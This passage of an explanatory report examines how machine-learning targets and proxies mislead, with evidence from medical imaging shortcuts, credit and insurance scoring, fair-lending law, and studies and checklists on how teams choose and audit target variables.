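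Analysts who knew this could delete sinusitis from the model. A record of high blood pressure is harder to deal with because it reflects both illness and care-seeking. High blood pressure raises the risk of stroke, but the record also shows that someone measured it. Mullainathan and Obermeyer observe that health data measure both inputs and outcomes imperfectly, and they warn that algorithms can reproduce and even magnify existing errors in human judgment. For example, if a hospital used the stroke model to decide whom to scan, it would give more scans to people who already get them and find more of their strokes. The strokes of patients reluctant to seek care would stay out of the next round of training data.

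In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared doctors' decisions to test patients for heart attacks with a model's estimates of risk. Because doctors can see things that never reach the database, Mullainathan and Obermeyer used patients' actual health outcomes to judge each kind of disagreement, rather than assuming that the model was right. They found that doctors tested many patients at predictably low risk who did not benefit.

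### Knee X-rays and beer

Medical images show the body more directly than insurance claims do, but researchers can test whether models trained on images have the same problem by training one to predict something the images shouldn't contain. Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling did this with knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American research project. Their models predicted whether patients avoided refried beans or beer, according to *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, a release from Dartmouth Health, the hospital system that led the work. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* reports that there were more than 25,000 X-rays, and ZME Science gives accuracies of 63% for beans and 73% for beer.

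Those percentages are hard to judge on their own. If 73% of the patients had avoided beer, a model that predicted that every patient avoided it would have scored 73%. But ZME Science reports that the results were statistically significant, so the images evidently held some information about diet.

The researchers attribute the result to the models using differences in X-ray equipment and markings between clinics. If people in one city drink more beer, anything that identifies that city's clinic will help predict beer drinking. The models could even learn the year a clinic took an X-ray. Age, sex and weight may also have contributed, because all three affect the knee and are probably correlated with diet. The experiment can't easily show how much each factor contributed, but none of these explanations involves beer changing the knee.

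A developer who trained a model on the same images to detect arthritis might accept high accuracy without asking where it came from. An implausible target removes that temptation, but it can't show how much an arthritis model would rely on the clinic, since that model could also use real signs of arthritis. Dartmouth Health reports that attempts to remove such shortcuts were only marginally successful, because a model that could no longer use one pattern would use another it had not used before.

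### Signs of treatment in the image

Shortcuts also affect ordinary medical targets. *SHORTKIT-ML* cites a case in which scanner identity perfectly predicted hip fracture labels. *RoentMod* describes how models can use the marker that shows a patient's left side. If the marker looks different in intensive care than in an outpatient clinic, it indicates how sick the patient is likely to be.

The best-known example involves pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, which then appears on later X-rays. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tested models trained on images with text, and all but one detected pneumothorax better when a drain was visible. The improvement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a measure of how well a model finds positive cases without raising false alarms. Drained patients may also have had larger and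 more obvious collapses, so a shortcut may not explain all of the improvement. As with the asthmatic pneumonia patients, however, the records mix the illness with its treatment, and a model that recognises collapsed lungs only after a doctor has found them is of little use to a hospital.

Testing a model at another hospital doesn't always expose a shortcut such as relying on chest drains, because other hospitals use them too. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* warns of the same problem in models developed during the pandemic. Their developers had often taken the positive images from one dataset and the negative images from another, so any difference between the datasets helped to predict the disease. Outside data can contain the same kinds of differences, and a model that relies on them will then still appear to work.

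### Demographic shortcuts at new hospitals

Networks can infer a patient's age, sex and self-reported race from a chest X-ray, often far better than radiologists can. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) examined whether disease models use this demographic information as a shortcut, and whether a correction made at one hospital still works at another. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston to predict three conditions and a fourth label, "no finding", for patients without disease. They tested the models on five other datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

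The researchers measured what a model had encoded by freezing its internal features and training a simple classifier to predict the demographic group from them. They also measured underdiagnosis, or how often a model misses disease in each group, and found gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. Models that encoded a group more strongly tended to have larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.82 for age on the "no finding" task and 0.59 for sex on pneumothorax. These correlations suggest, but don't prove, that the encoding caused the gaps, because a model can encode age without using it.

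Several training methods reduced the gaps on the Boston data. One gives more weight to whichever group the model serves worst, and another penalises internal features that reveal the group. Ordinary models missed an enlarged heart about 20 percentage points more often in one age group than in another. The corrected models nearly closed that gap while keeping a similar AUC. But on the "no finding" task, models with smaller gaps in underdiagnosis had larger differences in calibration between groups, so the same score could mean a different chance of disease for an old patient than for a young one.

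The corrections often failed to carry over to new hospitals. A model's overall accuracy in Boston predicted its accuracy elsewhere well, but its fairness in Boston did not reliably predict its fairness elsewhere. Yang and colleagues examined 16 combinations of task and demographic attribute. In five, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was positive but weak. Fairness did sometimes transfer, almost perfectly for age in detecting fluid around the lungs.

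A gap in error rates between men and women can appear when a model is applied to new data. One model trained on Stanford's data wrongly declared sick men and sick women healthy at nearly the same rate there. The same model was less suited to the Boston images, on which this error rose by 0.8 points for men and 3.9 points for women, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

Hospitals usually can't test a model everywhere before choosing it, so the researchers compared rules for choosing a model from Boston data alone, across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and attribute. Picking the model that encoded the least demographic information led to smaller gaps elsewhere than picking the model with the smallest gap in Boston. The direction of this result is more believable than the reported p-value, below 10⁻⁹³, which is too small to come from 42 cases and probably comes from counting repeated resamples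 of them as new data. There is also less evidence about race than about age and sex, because only the Boston and Stanford datasets included race.

Removing demographic information isn't always right. Sex directly affects the risk of breast cancer, and Yang and colleagues say that a model's reliance on such an attribute should match the attribute's true causal effect. Race may be related to disease through income or living conditions, and those relationships can differ between cities and change over time. A weight on race that is correct for patients in Boston could therefore be wrong for patients in Hanoi, even if the Boston model used no shortcuts.

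## Evidence from lending and insurance

The researchers who audited the hospital algorithm could compare its scores with blood tests from the same patients. Lenders have no repayment records for the applicants they reject. To test whether credit scores are less accurate for some groups than others, researchers first have to estimate whether those applicants would have repaid.

In *How Costly is Noise?*, the economists Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson tested a widely used credit score, VantageScore 3.0, in the American mortgage market. They linked the credit reports of 50 million anonymised people to property deeds, marketing data and public records on lenders. Their low-income group was the quarter of applicants with the lowest incomes, based on a credit bureau's estimates. Their minority group pooled all racial and ethnic minorities, whom they identified from names and addresses. That method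 misclassifies some people, which probably makes the groups look more alike than they are.

### Judging people who never got the loan

Blattner and Nelson counted an applicant as rejected if a mortgage lender had checked their credit but no new mortgage appeared within three quarters. They then followed the applicant's other debts, which more than 90% of applicants had. Anyone who fell 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within 24 months counted as a defaulter. A looser definition, such as one missed card payment, would have included more future mortgage defaulters but also many people who would have paid their mortgage on time.

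The two kinds of default were highly correlated among approved applicants, for whom both are on record. Nobody can check whether the correlation is as strong among rejected applicants, who defaulted more often on every type of loan. But excluding rejected applicants would have been worse, because the gaps between groups tended to be smaller among approved borrowers alone. A bank that tests a score only on its own customers will therefore tend to understate those gaps.

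| Applicants | AUC of the credit score | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 0.868 | 13.2% |
| Low income | 0.787 | 21.3% |
| Non-minority | 0.863 | 13.7% |
| Minority | 0.805 | 19.5% |

The AUC is 9% lower for low-income applicants and 7% lower for minority applicants. The last column, 1 minus the AUC, is the chance that the score ranks a future defaulter as safer than a future repayer. That chance is about 60% higher when both people have low incomes than when both have higher incomes, and about 40% higher for minority applicants than for non-minority applicants.

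### Where the noise comes from

Blattner and Nelson split the score's error into three parts:

score − true risk = approximation error + data error + irreducible error

Approximation error arises when one formula is applied to groups that need different ones. It is a plausible problem in credit scoring because American law keeps race out of the scores. Data error comes from records that are sparse or leave out something relevant. Irreducible error would remain even with the best possible records, for example because some people's incomes depend more on the state of the economy.

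To test for approximation error, the researchers trained their own models on 364,979 mortgage applicants, using up to 219 features from credit reports. They tried a separate model for each group and reweighted the training data so that both groups counted equally. Neither change narrowed the gap in accuracy much. The separate models relied on similar features in similar ways, so the gap was not caused by a shared model giving the features the wrong weights. This test covers only ranking within a group, not calibration.

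Data error matters more. The score had an AUC of 0.72 for people with one or two accounts on file and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Its AUC was also lower for people with a serious past default (0.72) than for people with none (0.82). Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts, and about twice as likely to have a serious past default.

Blattner and Nelson sorted credit files into nine types by thickness, past default and whether they included a mortgage. If the score were equally accurate for both groups within each type, the different mix of files alone would produce an AUC gap of 0.025 between minority and non-minority applicants, or 46% of the 0.054 gap in this comparison. The share for low-income applicants was 53%. They call this a back-of-the-envelope estimate, so both shares are best read as "about half".

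The other half is mostly in clean files, where a model has to predict a person's first default. Adding records of payday loans, which ordinary credit bureaus often lack, didn't help. Low-income and minority applicants with clean files defaulted more often, which would fit with less stable incomes, but this is only suggestive. Some other missing record, such as bank account transactions, could also be responsible.

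### What equal precision would change

To estimate how noise in credit scores affects loan approvals, Blattner and Nelson modeled a lender that combines the score with all its other information and gives noisier signals less weight. They estimated that the standard deviation of the score's noise is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others, which makes the variance nearly five times as large. Other things being equal, the lender should therefore give a minority applicant's score, relative to the group average, only about a fifth as much weight as it gives other applicants' scores.

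Lenders approved roughly 35% of minority applicants and more than 50% of non-minority applicants. When the researchers simulated equally precise scores for both groups, minority approvals rose by 8 percentage points, closing about half of the gap. Nearly half of the increase came from fewer rejections of people whom a lender would have approved if it had known their true risk. Strict cut-offs would be expected to produce such rejections, because noisy scores hide good applicants from a lender that rejects most people. For low-income applicants, approvals rose by only 0.8 points, partly because more precise scores also led to rejections of people whom lenders had been approving by mistake.

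The simulation assumes competitive lenders who know how noisy each applicant's score is. A lender that ignored this noise would respond differently. Equal precision may also be impossible, because fuller credit files would not make applicants' incomes more stable. The 8 points are therefore better read as a measure of how much noise disadvantages minority applicants than as a forecast for any particular reform.

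In another simulation, lenders had to base their decisions on the credit score alone. The gap in mistaken rejections widened, which suggests that the other information lenders use, such as the size of the loan relative to the house price, partly makes up for noisy scores. A lender that automated its decisions around the score could lose that benefit.

### Scores across the whole population

In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2025) linked credit records for more than 25 million people to census and tax data, so they didn't have to guess race from names. In 2020 the average score was 719 for white people, 670 for Hispanic people and 621 for Black people. These gaps are larger than those in studies of mortgage applicants, a group that seldom includes people with very poor credit.

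Whether the scores are biased depends on the test. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black people and 47% of white people fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the next four years, so by a calibration test the scores are too high for Black borrowers. But among people who did not fall behind in the next four years, Black people's scores were on average 71 points lower than white people's, which means they are too low by this second test.

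Both results can be true because the groups differ in how often they miss payments. A reliable payer from a group with more missed payments tends to have a credit file like those of people who later fall behind. When groups miss payments at different rates, no score can pass both tests unless it predicts perfectly. Blattner and Nelson show with simulated data that noise alone can also produce the calibration result, because people's true risk lies closer to their group's average than a noisy score suggests.

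Bakker and colleagues suggest that more accurate scores would widen the gap in average scores between Black and white people. This can be true even if more precise scores would also raise minority approvals, as another finding indicates, because a group's average score can fall while more of its members pass a strict cut-off. Better information lowers the scores of people who will miss payments and raises the scores of those who won't, and for someone just below the cut-off, only a higher score can change the decision.

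The two studies differ more on why some people have thin files. Blattner and Nelson emphasise that people who can't borrow can't build a record. Bakker and colleagues think missed payments early in adult life may have restricted people's credit. By age 25, 69% of Black people and 31% of white people had a record of a payment at least 90 days late. Differences in income over more than a decade explained only 30% of the racial gap in repayment. If early missed payments did restrict credit, fuller records would help reliable payers prove themselves but would leave much of the gap in scores.

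### Mistakes that produce no data

Because of selective labels, a lender is more likely to discover that it was too optimistic about a group than that it was too pessimistic. The lender from the start earns $100 on a repaid loan and loses $900 on a default, so it breaks even at a default rate of 10%. If it believes that newcomers without a credit file default 12% of the time, it rejects them all. Even if their true rate is 5%, it never collects the repayment records that would show the mistake. If it instead believed the rate was 5% when it was really 12%, it would lend to them and soon discover the error from its losses.

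The lender could approve 100 newcomers to find out how often they default. If 12 default, it loses $2,000. If 5 default, it earns $5,000 and learns that it can lend to similar people profitably. A model trained only to predict default among past borrowers doesn't account for the value of this information, so someone has to decide to pay for the test.

Rejection also affects a newcomer's applications to other lenders. Without a loan, the newcomer builds no repayment record, so the next score will be as noisy as the last. Blattner and Nelson call this lasting effect of a past lack of credit "credit score hysteresis". They use applicants' other debts to work around selective labels, but this fails for people with an empty file.

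Loans that banks make for some other reason can break the loop. Under the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, US regulators examine whether banks serve poorer areas, and banks lend more in those areas in the months before an exam. The exams come at fixed intervals, so their timing has little to do with the applicants. The extra loans therefore show how borderline applicants repay. If an exam leads to 10 additional loans and 3 additional defaults, for example, the default rate among those borrowers is 30%.

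Blattner and Nelson used this method on refinancing loans and estimated default rates at the margin of 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for non-minority borrowers. Across the groups they studied, marginal borrowers defaulted 1 to 6 percentage points more often than the average approved borrower. So lenders ranked applicants in roughly the right order, and the similar rates at the margin give no sign that they held minority applicants to a stricter standard. The banks made the extra loans to satisfy a regulator rather than to gather information, and those loans provide no evidence about applicants far below the cut-off.

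### Insurance scores and race

American car insurers also use credit histories. Their credit-based insurance scores predict the claims a driver will make, not whether the driver will pay the premium. Many people don't see why a late card payment should matter to a car insurer, and some suspect that the score is a proxy for race or income. Congress asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, to investigate.

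In the data for the FTC's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), the median Black customer scored at the 23rd percentile and the median Hispanic customer at the 32nd, compared with the 54th for white customers. The FTC found that scores also predict claims within each group. Low-scoring Hispanic drivers, for example, cost insurers more than high-scoring ones, so the score can't be only a stand-in for ethnicity.

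The score could still be partly a proxy for race, ethnicity or neighbourhood income. To measure this, the FTC fitted models of claims with and without controls for these characteristics. If the score gets some of its weight from standing in for them, adding the controls should reduce that weight. The table shows each model's estimate of how much more the lowest-scoring tenth of customers cost than the highest-scoring tenth.

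| Type of cover | Without controls | With controls | Share of the extra cost that disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries to others | 2.20 times | 2.10 times | 8% |
| Collision | 2.03 times | 1.93 times | 10% |
| Theft and other damage | 1.95 times | 1.74 times | 22% |

The FTC found no proxy effect for damage to other people's property. The figure for theft is the least certain, because the FTC lacked a good measure of how theft varies by area, and race may have stood in for that measure in the model with controls.

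Across all types of cover, using scores raised predicted claims by an average of 10% for Black customers and 4.2% for Hispanic customers. With the controls, the increases were 8.9% and 3.5%. By this measure, about a ninth of the increase for Black customers and a sixth of the increase for Hispanic customers came from the score acting as a proxy for race, ethnicity or income. Other common features had proportionally similar proxy effects. For example, the controls cut the effect of time with the insurer from 2.4% to 1.9% for Hispanic customers.

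The FTC concluded that scores have little effect as a proxy for race. Consumer groups strongly objected, and in a 2007 Consumer Federation of America statement, a lawyer for the National Consumer Law Center accused the FTC of downplaying its own findings on race. The two sides were partly answering different questions. A feature can raise one group's premiums by 8.9% without acting as a proxy for race, and customers who pay more may not care why.

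The estimate of the proxy effect may also be too low. The FTC knew only the average income of each customer's neighbourhood, so the score could still act as a proxy for income differences between neighbours. The data came from five insurers in 2000 and 2001, and one of the five commissioners dissented because she distrusted the data, according to insideARM's *Minorities Have Lower Credit Scores*.

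The FTC could not determine why credit history predicts claims. Drivers with savings may pay for small dents themselves, in which case the score would partly predict who files a claim rather than who drives badly. That difference matters to a regulator who wants premiums to reflect careful driving, but an insurer has little reason to care about it because it pays for claims, whatever the reason they are filed.

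The FTC also tried to build a score that narrowed the gaps between groups while predicting claims as well as its baseline model. The baseline used 15 of 180 credit variables, 6 of them about late payments. The FTC tried fitting a model to white customers only, adding controls for race and income while building the score, and discounting variables that differed greatly between groups. None of these models met both goals. The variables that differed most between groups, such as late payments and high balances, were also among the most useful for predicting claims.

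### Phones, spelling and shopping

Lenders can also use data unrelated to past debts. *On the Rise of FinTechs* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2018) studied 270,399 purchases from a German online furniture shop that ships its goods before customers pay. About 1% of the purchases went to debt collection. The shop recorded customers' "digital footprints", the paper's term for the information people leave by visiting or registering on a website.

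| Feature | Lower default rate | Higher default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Desktop, 0.74% | Mobile phone, 2.14% |
| Operating system | iOS, 1.07% | Android, 1.79% |
| Email provider | T-Online, 0.51% | Yahoo, 1.96% |
| Route to the shop | Price comparison and similar links, 0.64% | Paid advertisement, 1.11% |

Customers who mistyped their email address defaulted 5.09% of the time. Customers who ordered at night defaulted about twice as often as average.

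Ten such features together predicted default slightly better than a credit bureau's score, with an AUC of 0.696 against 0.683. A model using both reached 0.736. The two kinds of information overlap little, with a correlation of about 0.1.

Several of these features are proxies for income. Earlier research had found that owning an Apple device is one of the best predictors of being in the top quarter of earners, and T-Online sells relatively expensive internet packages. Berg and colleagues describe the device as an easy substitute for income data that are hard to collect. Spelling errors may reflect carelessness, but they may also reflect schooling or a customer's first language, as may the writing errors that lowered a language model's ratings of loan applications. Some features help detect fraud, which accounted for 10 to 15% of the defaults.

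A customer can't easily change a repayment history but can learn to type an address with both capital and lower-case letters, or to shop in the afternoon. If lenders used these features widely, people would have a reason to imitate good customers, and the features would become less predictive. Berg and colleagues also worry that people would become afraid to express their personality online.

A credit card company seems to have gone further and judged people by what they bought. In 2008 the FTC sued CompuCredit, which sold cards to people with poor credit, and then announced a settlement (*Subprime Credit Card Marketer to Provide at Least $114 Million*, 2008). The FTC alleged that the company monitored purchases on one of its cards for the first 90 days and might cut a customer's limit based on an undisclosed "behavioral" scoring model. Purchases that could count against a customer included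 tyre retreading, massage parlours, bars, billiard halls and marriage counselling, according to Consumerist's *Use Your Credit Card At A Marriage Counselor* (2008).

Such purchases might predict default because people retread tyres when they can't afford new ones, and divorce is expensive. But a customer who gives up marriage counselling to protect a credit limit has not become a safer borrower, and might become a riskier one. The FTC objected to the model because CompuCredit hadn't told customers about it. The settlement, which also covered other practices, did not resolve how well the purchases predicted default or whether a lender may use them if it tells customers.

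### Whether such features widen access

Lenders and insurers reasonably reply that ignoring a feature that predicts cost makes safe customers pay for risky ones, and that companies may respond by avoiding anyone they can't assess. New features can also help people the old ones leave out.

The German data support the second point. The credit bureau had no score for 6% of the purchases, and those customers defaulted more often, at 2.5%. In tests on data held out from training, the footprint ranked them by default risk as well as it ranked customers with a score (AUC 0.688 against 0.683). A lender could therefore have distinguished many safe customers without a score from risky ones. The published version, *On the Rise of FinTechs* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2020), adds that using the footprint affected access to credit and reduced default rates.

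However, the shop had already excluded customers whose predicted default rate, based partly on their footprint, was above 10%. The test shows how well the features rank the customers the shop accepted, whose purchases averaged about €318. It is weaker evidence of how well they would rank strangers seeking a large loan.

There is less evidence on how insurance scores affect access. The FTC thought scores might make insurers more willing to cover risky drivers, but it received little hard data on this. One indirect test is the share of drivers who have to buy cover from state-run programmes because no company will insure them. That share fell in the late 1990s, as insurers adopted scores, and then levelled off. The pattern was almost identical in states that didn't allow scores, so scores don't seem to have disrupted the market, and there is no sign that they opened it to more people.

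Having no credit history also mattered less to car insurers than it does to mortgage lenders. In the FTC's models, using scores raised predicted claims by 6% for people with no credit report and by 2% for people with thin files. An insurer can charge slightly more when a customer's risk is uncertain, whereas a mortgage lender often has to approve or reject the application. The case for alternative data is therefore strongest where missing information leads to rejection.

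### What the law says about proxies

American lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, which is treating people differently because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, which is when a rule that looks neutral disproportionately harms one group. In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020), the law professors Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz define proxy discrimination as a type of disparate impact in which a neutral-looking feature is useful to a company at least partly because it tracks the protected attribute, whether or not anyone intends it. The FTC's method of adding controls is one way to estimate how much of a feature's usefulness comes from tracking that attribute.

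Federal lending law has recently moved away from judging lenders by effects. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and from 1977 its implementing regulation included an "effects test" for neutral practices, as NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* recounts. In April 2025 an executive order directed agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their rules and enforcement. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the effects test in a rule published on 22 April 2026 and effective on 21 July.

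Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Such evidence will be rare when a model learns a proxy from data without anyone choosing it. According to the GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), the CFPB accepts that some consumers may face greater barriers to credit but expects others to benefit from lower prices or faster applications.

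In the US, disparate impact still applies to home loans under the Fair Housing Act and to other loans under some state laws, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). The CFPB's rule change therefore matters most for credit cards, personal loans and many car loans. Fair housing groups and two companies sued in May 2026 to overturn the rule. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that they didn't ask the court to suspend it in the meantime, and that the written arguments run until 12 January 2027.

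The European Union's AI Act puts duties on developers before anyone has shown harm. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they assess people's creditworthiness, or if they assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. Car insurance is not on the list. Developers of high-risk systems will have to examine their training data for biases and state their assumptions about what the data are meant to measure. For a lender's model, that should include the assumption that default within 12 months is a fair measure of creditworthiness. An amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

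## How teams choose a target and how the choice can be checked

A developer can say what a target measures only if someone on the team has thought about it. Studies of teams at work suggest that they often settle on a target gradually, as they learn which data they have and what a model can predict.

### From good leads to credit scores

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe six months with the data science team of a large American e-commerce company. One of the two researchers worked there as a data scientist and carried out more than 50 interviews. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, collected details of people who wanted a car loan but had poor credit or little credit history, and sold these "leads" to car dealers. Its project manager wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

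CarCorp's data had no column for lead quality. Some staff thought quality depended on a person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They agreed that a good lead brings a dealer business, and narrowed this down to whether a particular dealer would finance the person. The task then became matching people with dealers. CarCorp had processed almost two million leads that year, but few dealers reported whom they had approved, and the rest had little reason to start. The team dropped the target for lack of data.

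The team turned to credit scores. CarCorp couldn't legally get exact scores without people's consent, but it had approximate ranges for about 100,000 people, a tenth of its leads. The ranges came from different suppliers and overlapped. Business analysts pointed out that a score above 500 was widely thought to make approval much more likely, so the team simplified the target to whether a person scored above 500. The target was still ambiguous for people listed as 476–525, who could be on either side. The best model was only slightly more accurate than a coin flip.

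Free tax data by zip code didn't help. The team considered buying data from Experian, a credit bureau, but the data scientist couldn't tell whether the data would be useful without buying them. The team decided not to buy them, and two months later the company halted the project.

Passi and Barocas call the result a "chain of proxies". A credit score stood in for a dealer's decision, which stood in for whether a person could get finance, which stood in for lead quality. Each step was reasonable, but a credit score is itself a prediction of missed payments. The model would have been predicting that prediction for people with little credit history, whose scores are the least accurate.

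The choice also mattered to the people looking for loans. Matching would have given most of them some chance of reaching a dealer, but it would have copied the dealers' past preferences, including any prejudices. The 500 cutoff would have excluded people whom some dealers had been willing to finance, though it might also have introduced dealers to customers they usually overlooked. It isn't obvious which is fairer, and the team never explicitly discussed the question. They chose based on available data, cost and the wish to keep dealers happy. This was one project and it never produced a working model, but Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in several others at the company.

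### Strict about accuracy, flexible about meaning

Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed 15 data scientists in education and health care. They wanted a target to be valid, meaning that it measures what they intended. They also wanted it to be predictable and simple, require few resources, and be usable at other sites. They compromised on validity more readily than on accuracy. One of them would go ahead with a project only if the AUC was at least 0.7, but no single number measures validity, so a team can't set a similar minimum for it.

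One researcher who wanted to predict complications of diabetes began with heart disease, found it hard to predict and switched to kidney function. The features included kidney markers closely related to the new target's definition, so the model may have done little more than predict a measurement from itself. The researcher accepted this because the project was only meant to demonstrate a method.

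Improvising a target can also work well. A data scientist at a tutoring company had reading test scores from only a few schools. The team built a model to estimate those scores from pupils' performance in an early lesson, checked the model against the available scores, and used the estimates for pupils without scores.

Another team wanted to screen every clinic patient for coeliac disease. Its model predicted test results accurately, but doctors had ordered those tests only for patients who already looked ill. The team found no way around the problem and gave up the project. Checking the model's accuracy on held-out test results would not have revealed this flaw. The interviews can't show how often teams catch such problems, because the researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks and relied mostly on people's memories of past projects.

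### An experiment on choosing targets

Software can now train and test a model for each possible target within seconds. Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026), in *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, tested how this affects people's choice of target. They recruited 48 science and engineering students who had taken a course or tutorial in machine learning. The students used a survey about the Covid-19 pandemic to choose one target for identifying people whose grades had suffered and another for people whose mental health had. For each task, a target could be any one of ten yes-or-no survey items or any two joined by "or", which made 55 candidates.

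For any candidate target, the software reported the model's sensitivity, which is the share of positive cases the model found. The software had four versions, and each student used two. One version gave no recommendations. The others recommended the most relevant targets, the targets with the highest sensitivity, or targets that did well on both. A language model scored relevance by comparing the wording of the target with that of the goal. Its scores matched people's judgements about as well as those judgements matched one another.

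Students who saw no relevance scores chose targets that had higher sensitivity but were less relevant to the goal by more than one standard deviation. Students without recommendations tended to start with relevant targets and drift towards ones that were easier to predict. They apparently didn't notice, because students rated their final choices "moderately relevant" whichever version they used. Students whose recommendations combined both criteria took less time, averaging 286 seconds against 402 without recommendations, though this difference could be chance.

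Guo and colleagues call the drift "performance bias". They picked survey items for which relevance and sensitivity conflicted, so the study shows that the bias exists but not how common it is. Experts might resist it better than students. Sensitivity, the share of positive cases a model finds, may also have misled the students, because it usually rises when positive cases are more common, and joining two items with "or" makes them more common.

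The relevance scores helped, but similar wording is weak evidence that a target matches the goal. A language model might well score "medical spending" and "medical need" highly because they sound closely related, even though the two can differ.

### A procedure for checking a target

*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) turns the health-cost audit and later work with dozens of organisations into a procedure. An organisation first lists every algorithm it uses and assigns someone senior to keep the list up to date. It then checks each algorithm in roughly these steps.

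A team can write down the intended outcome by asking what decision the score informs and what the decision-maker would most like to know. It can then find out what the model actually predicts. In the playbook's main example, the head of a health team says that the software predicts "risk", and only the developer's promotional material shows that it predicts next year's costs.

**Teams should list how the target differs from the intended outcome, and for whom.** A clinic may want to know which patients will choose to skip an appointment, but its records of missed appointments include patients who had no transport. The five sources of target variable bias in *Ground(less) Truth* make a useful checklist. Teams should also record which errors matter most. In emergency triage, missing a heart attack does far more harm than giving a patient an unnecessary first look. In a care programme with few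 places, giving a place to the wrong patient also deprives someone else of it.

**A team can check its target by taking people with equal scores and comparing them on a second measure that is closer to the intended outcome.** In this invented example, a hospital has 250 places in a care programme and a model that predicts costs perfectly. Patient groups A and B are equally ill, but the hospital spends $2,000 a year per chronic condition on group A and $1,500 on group B. The table leaves out healthier patients, who would not get a place.

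| Group | Patients | Conditions each | Score and recorded cost | Places if ranked by cost | Places if ranked by conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 4 | $8,000 | 50 | 50 |
| A | 150 | 3 | $6,000 | 150 | 75 |
| B | 50 | 4 | $6,000 | 50 | 50 |
| B | 150 | 3 | $4,500 | 0 | 75 |

As in the health-cost audit, patients with equal scores have similar costs in both groups, so the model passes a check against its target. But at a score of $6,000, patients in group A have three conditions and patients in group B have four, which means the problem is the use of cost as the target. If costs had also differed at equal scores, the features or the training data might have been to blame.

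The playbook recommends a graph with the score on the horizontal axis, the second measure on the vertical axis and a separate line for each group, with 95% intervals. The intervals are needed because real patients with equal scores vary in how ill they are. If the number of conditions had a standard deviation of 2, the interval for the gap of one condition would run from about 0.4 to 1.6. The comparison is worth repeating with several measures, such as blood pressure and blood sugar, because each has its own faults.

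Teams can check a choice of target by retraining the model on alternative targets, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whose rank changes. In the example, a model that ranks patients by number of conditions, with ties broken at random, moves 75 places from group A to equally ill patients in group B. Group B's share of the programme rises from 20% to 50%. The total number of conditions among the chosen patients stays at 850, so a hospital that looked only at the total would see no difference.

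Sometimes a better target has been measured for only some people. One of the playbook's partners wanted to find patients with high blood sugar, but many patients had never been tested. The partner trained a model on tested patients only, applied it to everyone, and planned to send home testing kits to the untested patients with the highest predicted values.

Teams can check a model by testing it on later data. Epic, a health software company, claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A later study, described in *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), found 0.63. Data collected after a hospital starts acting on the scores are harder to interpret, because patients helped by the resulting care will turn out healthier than predicted. Teams can avoid this problem by calculating scores for a few months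 before anyone uses them.

If no available target passes these checks, the playbook advises suspending the algorithm or abandoning it.

### Checks added since 2021

In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan and colleagues recommend training a model on one target and testing it on several others that experts consider reasonable. For example, a lender could check whether a model trained to predict default within 12 months also predicts later missed payments and default on other debts. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023), a research agenda, suggests testing the target itself in a similar way, by checking whether it predicts related outcomes.

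They also recommend sensitivity analysis, which estimates how wrong the data would have to be to change the conclusion. In the invented hospital, the gap at a score of $6,000 would disappear if patients in group A actually had four conditions for every three on record. Staff can then judge whether that much under-recording is plausible.

The "Oracle Test", which comes from Chouldechova and colleagues, needs no data. Team members imagine a model that predicts the target perfectly and ask what would still worry them. The invented hospital has such a model and still turns away 150 patients in group B while admitting equally ill patients in group A.

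*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a statistical test of whether a model predicts something it shouldn't, such as race, at least as well as the outcomes it should predict. The analyst converts the model's score into a separate probability for each outcome, calculates each person's loss for each outcome, and compares the losses. In one example, a model used admission test scores and college grades to predict whether law students' first-year grades would be above the median. The model passed the test for gender but failed it for race, because race was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of students.

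That result is weak evidence of a problem because 93% of the students were white. A model with no information about race could give every student a 93% chance of being white, and its log loss would be only 0.07 for each white student. A model with no information about who will get above-median grades would have a log loss of 0.69 per student. Almost any model would therefore probably fail the test on these data. This may be why a version trained to hide race also failed, even though its correlation with race was 0.10 instead of 0.39. The AUC is better evidence of a problem, since the original model's score had an AUC of 0.89 for race and only 0.63 for first-year grades. Comparing each loss with the loss from guessing the average would make the test more useful.

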